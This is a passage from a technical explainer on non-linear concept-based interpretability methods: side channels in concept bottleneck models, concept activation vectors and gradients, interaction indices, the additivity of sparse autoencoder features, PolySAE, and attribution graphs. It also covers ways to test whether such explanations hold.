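The names on the list can be puzzling too. The paper gives the five concepts that the prover selected most often for each of six ImageNet classes, which were chosen because their concepts were clearly meaningful. For "candle", these were "candle", "candles", "advent", "yen" and "cover". A name doesn't show whether the concept's score was high or low, or whether it counted for or against the class.

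### Read-outs that see more than the scores

NCV gives its read-out less than the full set of concept scores, while many other models give theirs all the scores plus other information from the input. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* writes such a read-out as $f(c, \psi(x))$, where $\psi(x)$ is an unrestricted representation of the input. The path through $\psi(x)$ to the output is called a side channel.

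Concept embedding models have one built into each concept. For concept $i$, a neural network computes two vectors from the input, $e_i^+$ for "present" and $e_i^-$ for "absent", and the concept score $c_i$ mixes them:

$$e_i = c_i\,e_i^+ + (1 - c_i)\,e_i^-$$

Another neural network computes the output from all the mixed vectors. Setting $c_i$ to 1 by hand selects the "present" vector, but that vector still depends on the photograph and can contain any information that helps identify the bird.

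In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) estimated how much concept embedding models depend on the vectors. They trained the models on the CUB-200 bird photographs, then fitted new linear read-outs to the scores alone and to the vectors.

| Concept labels | Full model | Linear, from scores | Linear, from vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
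| Majority vote per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| One annotator per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 68.6% |

The scores alone fall 7 points short of the full model with majority-vote labels and 15 points short with individual labels. Non-linearity could explain some of this gap, because a linear read-out can't use interactions between scores. Saralajew and colleagues reply that the linear form doesn't cause the gap, because a linear read-out of the vectors nearly matches the full model. But the vectors may already contain combinations of concepts, which would let a linear read-out use interactions it couldn't compute from the scores.

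A second test does not depend on the form of the read-out. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept describes, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predicted species changed in 19% of cases. Changes in the photograph that barely affected the concept scores could therefore still change the output.

Side channels also weaken interventions. In the model from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, correcting a concept leaves the side channel unchanged, so the side channel can still support the old output. To limit this, training randomly switches the side channel off, which encourages the model to use concepts where they are enough.

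### Measuring reliance on a side channel

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) distinguishes two properties. A model is functionally interpretable if a person can understand the function that computes the output, and representation interpretable if that function uses only interpretable information. By these definitions, a CBM with a neural read-out is only representation interpretable. The Concept-based Memory Reasoner is functionally interpretable, but Debot and Marra count its selector as a side channel.

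Their Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the model's prediction stays the same when the side channel's value is replaced with a constant, such as its average over the training data.

A sample of test inputs gives only an estimate of this share. The paper's example gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points for 1,000 inputs, but the formula it cites gives 4.3. The score can also be high by chance. If 90% of a model's outputs are "no", replacing it with a constant "no" would give an SIS of 90%, even if the model ignored its concepts. The SIS is therefore best read alongside the model's accuracy without its side channel.

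Debot and Marra also add a penalty to the training loss for differences between the two runs. They tested it on photographs of celebrities' faces and on pictures of two handwritten digits, where the concepts are the digits and the output is their sum. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even for the sums, which can be computed from the concepts alone. The penalty was more effective than randomly switching the side channel off.

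Reducing this reliance sometimes lowers accuracy only slightly. Debot and Marra predicted whether a face is young using a linear read-out of concepts and unnamed side-channel values. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights were on unnamed values. Adding it put the largest weights on concepts such as grey hair and reduced accuracy across the face tasks from 84.94% to 84.75%.

On the digit sums, models with a neural read-out could remain accurate without using the side channel, but models with a linear read-out needed it to supply combinations of digits. The Memory Reasoner also needed the side channel at first, although its rules can in principle represent the sums. When Debot and Marra gave it rules from a decision tree and let it apply all its rules at once, it became almost perfectly accurate with almost no reliance on the side channel.

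## How are non-linear effects found in a network that is already trained?

Most of the models described so far were designed to contain concept scores, but an ordinary network has no concept layer. To learn how its output depends on concepts, researchers first have to find the concepts in its activations, then change the activations and see how the output responds. Either step can involve a non-linear relationship, and a method that handles one step well can entirely miss a non-linear relationship in the other.

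### Concepts as directions

The most common method is the concept activation vector (CAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) describes how it works. For the concept "striped", a person collects images with and without stripes. Each image produces a list of activations $h$ at a chosen layer. A linear classifier learns weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for the striped images and negative for the others. The CAV is $w$, which points in the direction in which activations become more typical of stripes.

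The next step tests whether the concept affects the output. Let $f(h)$ be the probability of "zebra", which the layers after $h$ compute. Its gradient $\nabla f(h)$ lists how fast $f$ changes with each activation. The sensitivity to stripes is the directional derivative, which is the slope of $f$ along the CAV:

$$S(h) = \frac{w \cdot \nabla f(h)}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

If $S$ is positive, a small step towards "striped" raises the probability of "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which $S$ is positive.

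### Concepts that are not directions

A CAV describes a concept well only if a flat boundary separates the activations with the concept from those without it. *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) removes this requirement by replacing the linear classifier with a function $g(h)$ that can have any smooth form. In practice, $g$ is a copy of the original network, fine-tuned to predict the concept. The method then calculates how much the output changes per unit of change in the concept.

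If $h$ were a single number, the chain rule would give the answer, $f'(h)/g'(h)$. A layer has many activations, so many different small steps raise the concept by the same small amount $\varepsilon$. For example, one step might change only a bird's colour, and another might change its colour and its shape. To a first approximation, a step $\delta$ raises the concept by $\nabla g \cdot \delta$, so any step with $\nabla g \cdot \delta = \varepsilon$ will do. Bai and colleagues choose the shortest one, which contains no movement that leaves the concept unchanged. It runs along $\nabla g$:

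$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla g}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2}$$

This step changes the output by $\nabla f \cdot \delta$. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the Concept Gradient:

$$\text{CG}(h) = \frac{\nabla g(h) \cdot \nabla f(h)}{\lVert \nabla g(h) \rVert^2}$$

If $g$ is linear, $\nabla g$ is the CAV, and the formula differs from $S$ only by a factor of $\lVert w \rVert$. The sign is the same, but the two can rank concepts differently. For example, suppose the output is $10h_1 + h_2$ and the concepts are $c_1 = 100h_1$ and $c_2 = h_2$. The output equals $0.1c_1 + c_2$, and the Concept Gradient correctly gives 0.1 and 1. The CAV sensitivities are 10 and 1, so they rank the concepts in the wrong order. But Bai and colleagues found that the choice of scaling made almost no difference in the trained networks they tested.

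The first test of the Concept Gradient used an artificial problem in which the output is $0.36c_1 + 0.23c_2$ and each concept is the sine of one input. The typical error in the estimated weights was about 0.06 for the Concept Gradient and at least 0.19 for CAVs, though some of the CAV error may come from how CAVs are scaled. The output is linear in the concepts, and only the relationship between inputs and concepts is curved. The test therefore shows that the method can handle a non-linear encoding of concepts, but not whether it can describe a concept's non-linear effect on the output.

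They also ranked the 112 CUB-200 bird concepts by their importance for each photograph. For one network, the top 30 included 98% of the concepts present in the photograph, compared with 73% for CAVs. A good concept detector could do well on this test without measuring any effects, because a concept that is present may have no influence on the output and an absent one may matter a great deal.

The formula can also treat all the concepts together. In an example from Bai and colleagues, the output is $x_0 + x_1$ and the concepts are $c_0 = x_0$ and $c_1 = x_0 + 0.1x_1$. The gradients are 1 for $c_0$ and 1.09 for $c_1$ when the concepts are treated separately, but −9 and 10 when they are treated together, because the output equals $10c_1 - 9c_0$. Like a weight in a linear read-out, each joint gradient measures the effect of raising one concept while the other stays fixed, whereas the separate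 gradients let the other concept change too.

Bai and colleagues prefer the separate version because the joint one put only 31% of the birds' concepts in the top 30, while a random ranking would put about 27% there. This shows that the joint version is poor at listing what is in the photograph, but not which version better describes how the output depends on the concepts.

### Regions instead of directions

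A concept may also occupy several separate areas of activation space. Crabbé and van der Schaar give the example of a network that classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras. The network has to separate the four classes, but it doesn't have to group the striped animals together. If tigers and zebras are at opposite corners of a square, with lions and cows at the other two, no straight line separates the striped animals from the rest, so the XOR problem also arises in how the network encodes the concept of stripes.

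Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore use a classifier that can draw a curved boundary. The area on the striped side of the boundary is the concept activation region. Their TCAR score for stripes and zebras is the share of zebra images whose activations fall inside that region.

The TCAR score's formula uses only the activations and the images' classes, so the score does not measure an effect on the output. Replacing every later layer with random operations would not change it. If a network detected stripes but did not use them to compute its output, the score for zebras would still be close to 1.

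In the main comparison, on bird photographs, TCAR scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the true share of each species' photographs that show a concept, compared with 0.52 for TCAV scores. But TCAR estimates that share, so an accurate concept detector would match it whether or not the network used the concept. TCAV measures the direction of a concept's effect, and there is no particular reason for that to match how common the concept is.

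Crabbé and van der Schaar also examined a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, trained on records from a cohort of 171,942 men. A classifier used the network's activations to identify the grade that doctors assign to a tumour with 90% to 100% accuracy, although the grade was not among the network's inputs. The classifier needed only a flat boundary here. This is good evidence that the network encodes the grades but weaker evidence that it uses them, because the grade can be worked out from two of the inputs and some trace of it would probably remain in the activations even if the network did not use it.

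### A slope is not a curve

The Concept Gradient does measure an effect on the output, but only for a small step from one point. Suppose a concept score $c$ is evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the output is $y = (c - 0.5)^2$, the U-shape that a weighted sum misses. The slope is $2(c - 0.5)$:

| Concept score | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
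| Slope | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The average slope is

$$\int_0^1 2(c - 0.5)\,dc = 0$$

even though the concept completely determines the output. A TCAV score would be 50%, because half the slopes are positive. Averaging the sizes of the slopes and ignoring their signs gives 0.5, which reveals that the concept matters but not how.

The individual slopes contain more information than their average. Plotting each slope against its concept score gives a line that rises from −1 to 1, and adding up the slopes from left to right recovers the U-shape, apart from a constant. This is harder in a real network because images with different scores for one concept also differ in other ways.

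Slopes can reveal interactions in the same way. For "Either Dog or Car", the output is $c_1 + c_2 - 2c_1c_2$, so the slope for the dog score is $1 - 2c_2$. This slope is 1 when there is no car and −1 when there is a car. The average slope is zero if half the photographs contain a car, but a plot of the dog's slope against the car score shows the reversal.

Even such plots can miss a threshold. If the output jumps from 0 to 1 when a concept score passes 0.5, the slope is zero at both 0.1 and 0.9. Only a large step from 0.1 to 0.9 reveals the concept's effect.

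### Different ways to divide one interaction

Researchers can take a large step by removing a whole feature. They can measure interactions directly by recording the output for many subsets of features. An interaction index then summarizes in one number how a pair of features interacts across different sets of other features.

*Faith-Shap* compares the rules of several such indices. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every set of other features the same weight, while the Shapley interaction index gives every size of set the same weight. The Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap also require efficiency, which means that the values for all single features and pairs must add up to the output with every feature present minus the output with none present. Shapley-Taylor gives each single feature the effect it has on its own and divides the rest among the pairs. Faith-Shap chooses the values whose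 sums come closest to the actual outputs across all subsets, with some subset sizes weighted more than others.

Take an AND of three features, where the output is 1 if all three are present and 0 otherwise. Its exact expansion has one term, which belongs to the triple. An index that stops at pairs has to put that effect somewhere else, and the formulas give these results:

| Index | Each single feature | Each pair | Sum of all six numbers |
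|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2.25 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

Each of the four rows is correct under its own index's definition. The four indices would agree on every pair if no interaction involved more than two features, so disagreement about the pairs is a sign of interactions among three or more features, which none of these lists includes.

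The indices can even disagree about the sign of an interaction. In an example from *Faith-Shap*, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1 unit, and each pair loses 0.1 because people sometimes fail to cooperate. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the numbers in the description. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, since nobody achieves anything alone, so it has to divide the total output of 5.5 among the 55 pairs, which gives each pair +0.1. Somebody who saw only the +0.1 would conclude that people work better together, although each additional colleague makes the others less productive.

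### Do the effects of SAE features add up?

People often explain a language model's output by listing the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that contributed to it, so these features are a natural place to look for interactions. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how close to additive the features' effects on the output are after passing through the later non-linear layers, in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*.

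For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and one token. They then chose a random subset $S$ to keep and subtracted the contributions of the others from the activations:

$$h(S) = h - \sum_{i \notin S} s_i d_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction. The rest of the activations stayed the same, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. The remaining layers then ran as usual, and Ma and colleagues recorded one number, $g(S)$, such as the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one.

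Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, of which they tried 384 per prompt. They used 256 of these to fit an additive model $a_1(S)$, which has a constant and one weight for each feature that stays. The other 128 tested its predictions. A second model, $a_2(S)$, also has a weight for each of the 120 pairs. The SAE additivity residual is the share of the variation in the output that a model leaves unexplained:

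$$\text{SAR}_r = \frac{\text{average of } \big(g(S) - a_r(S)\big)^2}{\text{variance of } g(S)}$$

For the best possible additive model, $\text{SAR}_1$ is 0 if the effects add up exactly. It is 1/3 for an AND or OR of two features and 1 for an XOR. Ma and colleagues prove that when each feature has an even chance of staying, the part that pairs explain is

$$\text{SAR}_1 - \text{SAR}_2 = \frac{1}{16V}\sum_{i<j} \bar{I}_{ij}^{\,2}$$

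where $V$ is the variance of the output and $\bar{I}_{ij}$ is the average interaction between features $i$ and $j$ over all contexts. Because of the squares, a positive interaction in one pair cannot cancel a negative one in another. An interaction that changes sign between contexts can still average to zero, but it then remains in $\text{SAR}_2$. For a three-way XOR, where several pairwise indices return zero, $\text{SAR}_1$ and $\text{SAR}_2$ are both 1.

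The main tests used three language models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) and six behaviours: copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling a fact, working out who receives something in a sentence, and comparing two numbers. Across the 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the typical $\text{SAR}_1$ ranged from 1.5% to 8.2%, so the additive model explained more than 90% of the variation.

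The predicted order of the test subsets also closely matched the actual order. Rank fidelity, the correlation between the two orders, averaged 0.978 for the additive model and 0.996 with pairs, where 1 is a perfect match. When Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen triples, the predictions were worse in all 18 combinations, so the improvement with pairs doesn't come merely from having more coefficients.

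### Is the additivity due to the features?

The effects might add up only because the remaining layers are close to linear over such small changes. If so, any other way of dividing the same activations into 16 parts would work equally well. Ma and colleagues tested this by mixing the 16 contributions with random rotations that preserve their total and the space they span. The rotated parts no longer correspond to individual features. This table gives $\text{SAR}_1$ for six of the 18 combinations:

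| Model and behaviour | SAE features | Rotated parts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, verb agreement | 2.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 6.3% | 17.8% |
| Llama, recalling facts | 8.0% | 13.8% |
| Gemma, copying names | 4.1% | 8.3% |
| Gemma, who receives something | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Mistral, comparing numbers | 6.5% | 6.6% |

The SAE features had the lower residual in all 18 cases, though the last row is nearly a tie. The features therefore seem to be better units for an additive explanation than arbitrary parts. But even the rotated parts never left more than 18% unexplained, so much of the additivity comes from the later layers.

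Results from other layers support this. In Mistral, the residual for recalling facts was 26.6% at layer 8 and 5.5% at layer 24. The residual fell between the earliest and latest layers tested in eight of nine comparisons, and the rotated parts followed the same pattern. The main results come from fairly late layers, where less non-linear computation remains, so an explanation based on features from earlier layers has to account for more interactions.

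Two limits of the test affect what a low residual means. First, each feature is either fully present or fully absent, so the test measures only two points on that feature's curve and cannot detect a threshold or a U-shape in its effect. Second, the residual can depend on how much of each contribution is subtracted. When Ma and colleagues subtracted only half, the residual fell in eight of nine cases, as one would expect if the later layers depart further from linearity when the change is larger.

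The additive model also uses the weights that fit best across all the subsets, which can differ from the effects a researcher would measure by removing one feature at a time. Suppose either of two features is enough to produce an output of 1. When both are present, removing one changes nothing, so the two separate effects sum to zero, but removing both lowers the output to 0. The best additive model gives each feature a weight of 1/2 and explains two-thirds of the variation. A low $\text{SAR}_1$ shows that good weights exist, but researchers need to test combinations of features to find them.

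### Adding features is different from removing them

SAE features are also useful for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations to change a model's behaviour. Ma and colleagues took 16 steering directions that other researchers had published for Llama-3.1 8B and tried 1,024 combinations of them. For each combination, they measured Llama's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14 subject areas. They fitted their models to half of the combinations and predicted the accuracy for the rest.

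| | Removing features | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the activations | Subtracts active features at one layer | Adds one fixed direction at each of 16 layers |
| Output | Logit or difference between logits, for one prompt | Accuracy on 1,400 questions |
| Unexplained by additive model | 1.5% to 8.2% | 64% |
| Rank fidelity, additive model | 0.978 | 0.587 |
| Rank fidelity with pairs | 0.996 | 0.779 |

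An additive explanation that works for removing features can therefore be a poor guide to steering with them. Adding pair terms helps a great deal in the steering test but still leaves 39% of the variation unexplained. It raised rank fidelity from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry, but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.42 in law and slightly in three other subjects. The pair model fits 137 coefficients to only 512 combinations, so it may be fitting accidental patterns in some subjects.

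The two tests differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate a single cause. A direction added at layer 12 changes the activations that reach layer 14, where the next direction has its effect. Steering also adds directions even when the prompt wouldn't have activated those features, which can push the activations further from their usual range. The number of directions also matters, since $\text{SAR}_1$ was 26% with six directions and 79% with 20 in a smaller version of the steering test.

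The choice of output probably contributes as well. Each answer is scored as right or wrong, so changes in the logits can go undetected until they are large enough to change the answer. Suppose the correct option's logit is 3 below the leading one, and each of two directions raises it by 2. Neither direction alone changes the answer, but together they make it correct. Accuracy then behaves like an AND, even though the effects on the logit simply add. Some of the interactions in the steering test may therefore come from measuring accuracy, and repeating the test with logits would show how many.

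### Interactions inside the decoder

Another way to find interactions is to include them in the SAE. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, argue that a plain sum of features cannot represent how concepts combine into new ones. If a text mentions Starbucks, an ordinary SAE can either use a separate "Starbucks" feature, which hides how the meaning is built up, or activate "star" and "coffee", which would look the same if the text merely mentioned a star and some coffee. PolySAE adds terms for pairs and triples of features:

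$$h \approx b + \sum_i s_i d_i + \sum_{i,j} s_i s_j d_{ij} + \sum_{i,j,k} s_i s_j s_k d_{ijk}$$

The model adds the direction $d_{ij}$ when features $i$ and $j$ are active together. The encoder, which computes the strengths, is the same as in an ordinary SAE.

With 16,384 features there are 134 million pairs, too many to give each its own direction. PolySAE instead computes a small number of weighted sums of the strengths, typically 64, and squares each one. Squaring produces the products automatically:

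$$(u_1s_1 + u_2s_2)^2 = u_1^2s_1^2 + 2u_1u_2s_1s_2 + u_2^2s_2^2$$

Each square has one learned direction, so every $d_{ij}$ is a mixture of the same 64 directions. Cubing the sums gives the terms for triples of features. For GPT-2 Small, this makes the SAE only about 3% larger. The formula also contains $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$, so a single feature's contribution can be non-linear too.

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with three kinds of SAE on four language models. PolySAE's reconstruction error was lower in three of the 12 comparisons, equal in two and higher in seven, so its extra terms for products of features did not improve accuracy overall. If such products made up a large part of the activations, we would expect these terms to reduce the error. PolySAE's constraints may prevent this, but the result gives no evidence that the ordinary sum of features leaves out much of the activations.

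The individual features became more useful. When a classifier used a single feature to recognise a topic, language or sentiment, its average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose by about 8 points. The score rose from about 66 to 78 on GPT-2 Small, but by less than a point in one comparison on Gemma-2-2B. Koromilas and colleagues suggest that the pair and triple terms capture variation due to context, so each feature can represent mainly one meaning.

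To find out whether the pairs have a meaning, the PolySAE paper looks at which ones PolySAE weights heavily. These weights had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often the two features occur together, so they don't just reflect co-occurrence, though random weights would also have a low correlation. GPT-4o-mini then rated 70,000 pairs with non-negligible weights for how well each matched a compound of its two features, and about 12% scored above 0.9. Pairs such as "surgery" and "trans" for gender reassignment surgery are easy to understand, but the 12% would be easier to judge if we knew how often random pairs score above 0.9.

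### Reconstruction and output are separate questions

A pair term in PolySAE describes how two features combine in the activations. It doesn't show that they combine non-linearly in their effect on the output. Suppose two features are each on or off, and the activations are

$$h = b + s_1d_1 + s_2d_2 + s_1s_2d_{12}$$

If the output is a weighted sum $w \cdot h$ of the activations, the interaction in the output is $w \cdot d_{12}$. This is zero whenever $w$ is orthogonal to $d_{12}$, however large the pair term is.

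Conversely, the output can have an interaction even when the activations are an exact sum with no pair term. For example, if later layers compute $\max(0, s_1 + s_2 - 1)$, the output is 1 only when both features are on, so the interaction is 1. Ma and colleagues subtracted each feature's contribution from the activations separately, so any interaction they measured must have come from the later layers.

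Ma and colleagues also compared six SAEs for a smaller Gemma model and found that reconstruction error barely predicted where additive explanations fail. Across prompts, its correlation with how often the additive model got the direction of an effect wrong was between −0.11 and −0.01, compared with 0.27 to 0.43 for $\text{SAR}_1$. An SAE with lower reconstruction error therefore doesn't necessarily have features with additive effects.

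PolySAE's steering test also doesn't show whether the pair term itself affects the output. Koromilas and colleagues added the directions of two features, $d_i + d_j$, to GPT-2's activations and checked whether a target word that combines them became more likely. With "canada" and "oil", PolySAE's directions led the model to write about the Keystone XL pipeline, while an ordinary SAE's led it to write about the Trans Mountain pipeline. PolySAE did better than the ordinary SAE on 21 of 27 such targets. This is evidence that PolySAE learns better individual directions, but the test left out the pair direction $d_{ij}$. Measuring its effect would require adding it separately.

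### Graphs that are linear for one prompt

Attribution graphs trace a path from the words of a prompt, through the features they activate, to the model's next word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds them with a replacement model. Many of the non-linear steps in a language model take place in blocks called multi-layer perceptrons. The replacement model replaces these blocks with a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but is trained to reproduce the blocks' output instead of its own input.

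Each arrow in the graph gives the direct effect of one feature on another, and the effects arriving at a feature add up. This looks like a chain of weighted sums, even though the network is full of non-linear steps. Two of these steps, attention and normalisation, remain after the transcoder replaces the perceptrons. Attention carries information from earlier words to later ones, with weights that depend on the activations. Normalisation divides the activations by a measure of their overall size.

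According to *Paper of the Day*, a summary of the work, the method freezes the attention weights and the normalisation denominators at their values for the prompt. The effects between features then become linear, because freezing one factor of a product leaves the other multiplied by a constant. Suppose a feature at an earlier word has a strength $v$ of 2 and the later word attends to it with a weight $a$ of 0.8. The later word receives $av = 1.6$, and the graph's arrow has a weight of 0.8. If $v$ falls to 1, the graph predicts that the later word will receive 0.8. In the real model, the change might also reduce the attention weight to 0.2, so that the later word receives only 0.2.

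The graph for another prompt can therefore have different arrows between the same features. This resembles LICEM, which generates new weights for every input. Each explanation is a weighted sum, and the non-linearity lies in how the weights change between inputs. A graph shows what information attention carried, but because the attention weights are frozen, it doesn't explain why the model attended to a particular word.

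The graphs also leave out features that are inactive on the prompt. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for making these graphs, computes direct effects only from the input words, the features with non-zero activations, and error nodes, which represent what the transcoders fail to reproduce. If one feature was keeping another below its threshold, removing the first could activate the second, but the graph has no arrow for this. The graphs therefore only partially reveal the steps behind an output, as Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) notes.

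Users can check a graph with *circuit-tracer* by changing feature values and rerunning the model. A graph with fixed arrows cannot show an interaction between two features. To measure the interaction, users need four runs, one for each combination of changed and unchanged features.

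## How can one tell whether a non-linear explanation still explains?

A non-linear explanation can describe a model exactly and still be too complicated for anyone to follow, or it can be easy to follow but wrong. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls a model simulatable if a person can inspect all of it at once and work out its output for a given input, and decomposable if they can analyse each part separately. An additive read-out with 112 curves is decomposable, but few people could simulate it.

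Researchers test explanations by measuring their size, by correcting concepts and watching the output, by retraining the model, and by asking people to use the explanations. An explanation can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

### The smallest explanation depends on the measure

Suppose a photograph scores 1 point if it contains either a dog or a car but not both, 2 points for a bench and 4 points for a boat. With hard concepts $c_1$ to $c_4$ in that order, an equation for the score is

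$$y = (c_1 - c_2)^2 + 2c_3 + 4c_4$$

An additive read-out with one pair is $s_{12}(c_1, c_2) + s_3(c_3) + s_4(c_4)$, where $s_{12}$ is a table of four numbers and $s_3$ and $s_4$ have two values each. A decision tree has to test all four concepts on every path, because each one always affects the score.

| Measure | Decision tree | Equation | Additive read-out with one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 31 | 13 | 9 |
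| Leaves | 16 | 7 | 4 |
| Depth | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Terms in the sum | none | 3 | 3 |
| Numbers to read | 16 | 3 | 8 |
| Steps for one photograph | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The additive read-out has the fewest nodes, the equation has the fewest numbers, and the tree takes the fewest steps. The node count also depends on notation, since writing the square as $c_1 + c_2 - 2c_1c_2$ raises the equation's count from 13 to 17 without changing any output.

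Depth can be especially misleading. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) describes how to convert an additive model whose curves are step functions into a tree with at most one level per input. With ten concepts and five steps per curve, the tree is only ten levels deep but can have $5^{10}$ leaves, almost ten million.

Counting nodes also favours models that put more inside each node. The trees in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) use a curve for each test. In one of them, three nodes would each need at least three more splits in an ordinary tree, but the paper acknowledges that a curve can be harder to interpret than a threshold. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) puts curves inside equations, so a reader needs a plot of each curve as well as the formula. Some counts omit whole parts of a model. The node count for a mixture of linear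 experts leaves out the selector, and the Neural Concept Verifier's list of 32 concepts leaves out the network that combines them.

To find out which kinds of complexity make formulas hard for people, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, collected 2,672 answers from 334 people. Some questions asked for a formula's output at given inputs, and others asked about its behaviour, such as whether it is bounded. From the correctness of the answers and people's confidence in them, they fitted a score for interpretability:

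$$79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_f - 4.5\,n_c$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of nodes, $n_o$ is the number of operations, $n_f$ is the number of operations beyond basic arithmetic, such as sines and square roots, and $n_c$ is the number of times one of these is nested directly inside another. Adding one more variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points. Adding a sine lowers it by 4.1 points, or by 8.6 if the sine is nested, which is about as much as nine or ten extra variables. These numbers are rough, because the score explains only about half of the variation in the answers and many of the respondents came from universities or a mathematics forum. Still, they suggest that minimising the number of nodes can produce formulas that are short but hard to understand.

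### Correcting a concept

An explanation's size has no bearing on whether it is true. A more direct test is to correct a concept and compare the change in the output with the change the explanation predicts.

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, define a related quantity, intervenability, as the average improvement that corrections bring:

$$\text{average of } \big[L(\hat{y}, y) - L(\hat{y}', y)\big]$$

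The loss $L$ measures how far an output is from the correct answer $y$, and $\hat{y}$ and $\hat{y}'$ are the outputs before and after the correction. A high value shows that correcting the concepts improves the output, but not that anyone understands how the output depends on them. Laguna and colleagues also apply the measure to ordinary networks. They train a probe to predict concepts from a network's activations, search for nearby activations that match the corrected concepts, and run the remaining layers on those. On chest x-rays, networks they had fine-tuned for intervenability were more intervenable than CBMs, even though the later layers were as hard to interpret as before.

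When the read-out is itself the explanation, as with an equation or a tree, an intervention always changes the output as the explanation predicts. Comparing predicted and actual changes is informative for explanations that only approximate a network, such as extracted formulas. For an exact read-out, it is more useful to check whether the output is correct after the intervention. Tests of this kind supported the learned equations for arithmetic and the pendulum.

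Non-linear read-outs have a particular weakness here, because corrections can create combinations of concepts that never occurred in training. Suppose the training photographs for "Either Dog or Car" include a dog alone, a car alone and neither, but never both. A linear read-out that classifies all three cases correctly has $b < 0$, $b + w_1 > 0$ and $b + w_2 > 0$. Adding the last two inequalities and subtracting $b$ gives

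$$b + w_1 + w_2 > -b > 0$$

so it must output "yes" for a photograph with both. This is wrong, but a user can foresee it from the weights. A neural network or a tree could fit the same three cases and output either "yes" or "no" for the fourth. If the encoder misses a dog next to a car, correcting that mistake produces exactly the combination for which the training data provide no answer.

Such combinations are common. With majority-vote labels, the CUB-200 bird photographs have at most 200 different lists of values for the 112 concepts, one per species. If the encoder makes several mistakes, a person who corrects them one at a time will usually produce intermediate lists that match no species. Curves have a similar problem when a correction sets a soft score to exactly 0 or 1 and few training scores were that extreme. Before trusting a corrected output, one can count how many training examples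 had a similar combination. Training the read-out on randomly corrected scores would also help if the correct outputs for the new combinations are known.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training encourages a CBM's component for "striped" to predict stripes but does not stop it from also encoding information about the rest of the photograph. Intervening to correct a mistake about stripes can therefore delete that other information too.

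Researchers tested whether a concept representation carries information beyond the concept labels by leaving some properties off the list of concepts. In computer-generated scenes where the task was to name an object's shape, the concept representation of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) removed 18% of the uncertainty about the floor and wall colours, beyond what the true concept labels revealed. For an ordinary network, the figure was 46%. The CBM's representation also removed 21% of the uncertainty about orientation, which was irrelevant to the task.

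Almudévar and colleagues then added a penalty for any information in a component that its concept label could not predict. The strongest penalty eliminated the leakage in these scenes, but accuracy fell from 100% to 30%, which suggests that the CBM had mostly relied on properties missing from its concept list. They also found that correcting several concepts could increase a CBM's error. On the AwA2 animal photographs, where none of the models leaked much, correcting concepts worked about equally well for all of them.

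The word "never" in Almudévar and colleagues' title is too strong for models whose read-outs receive only hard concepts. They accept that such designs impose a kind of bottleneck and respond better to interventions. For models with soft scores, a simple check is to take only the scores that already round to the right value and replace them with that value. None of these concepts was wrong, so a large drop in accuracy suggests that the read-out was using extra information in the scores. The leaky dog-and-car model described earlier would fail this check.

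### Different formulas can fit equally well

Concepts that always occur together, such as "red belly" ($c_1$) and "red breast" ($c_2$) in the earlier example, leave their interaction as ambiguous as their weights. If the output is 1 when both are present and 0 when neither is, all of these formulas fit perfectly:

| Formula | Neither | Both | Belly only | Breast only | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
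| $c_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $(c_1 + c_2)/2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $c_1c_2$ (AND) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| $c_1 + c_2 - c_1c_2$ (OR) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

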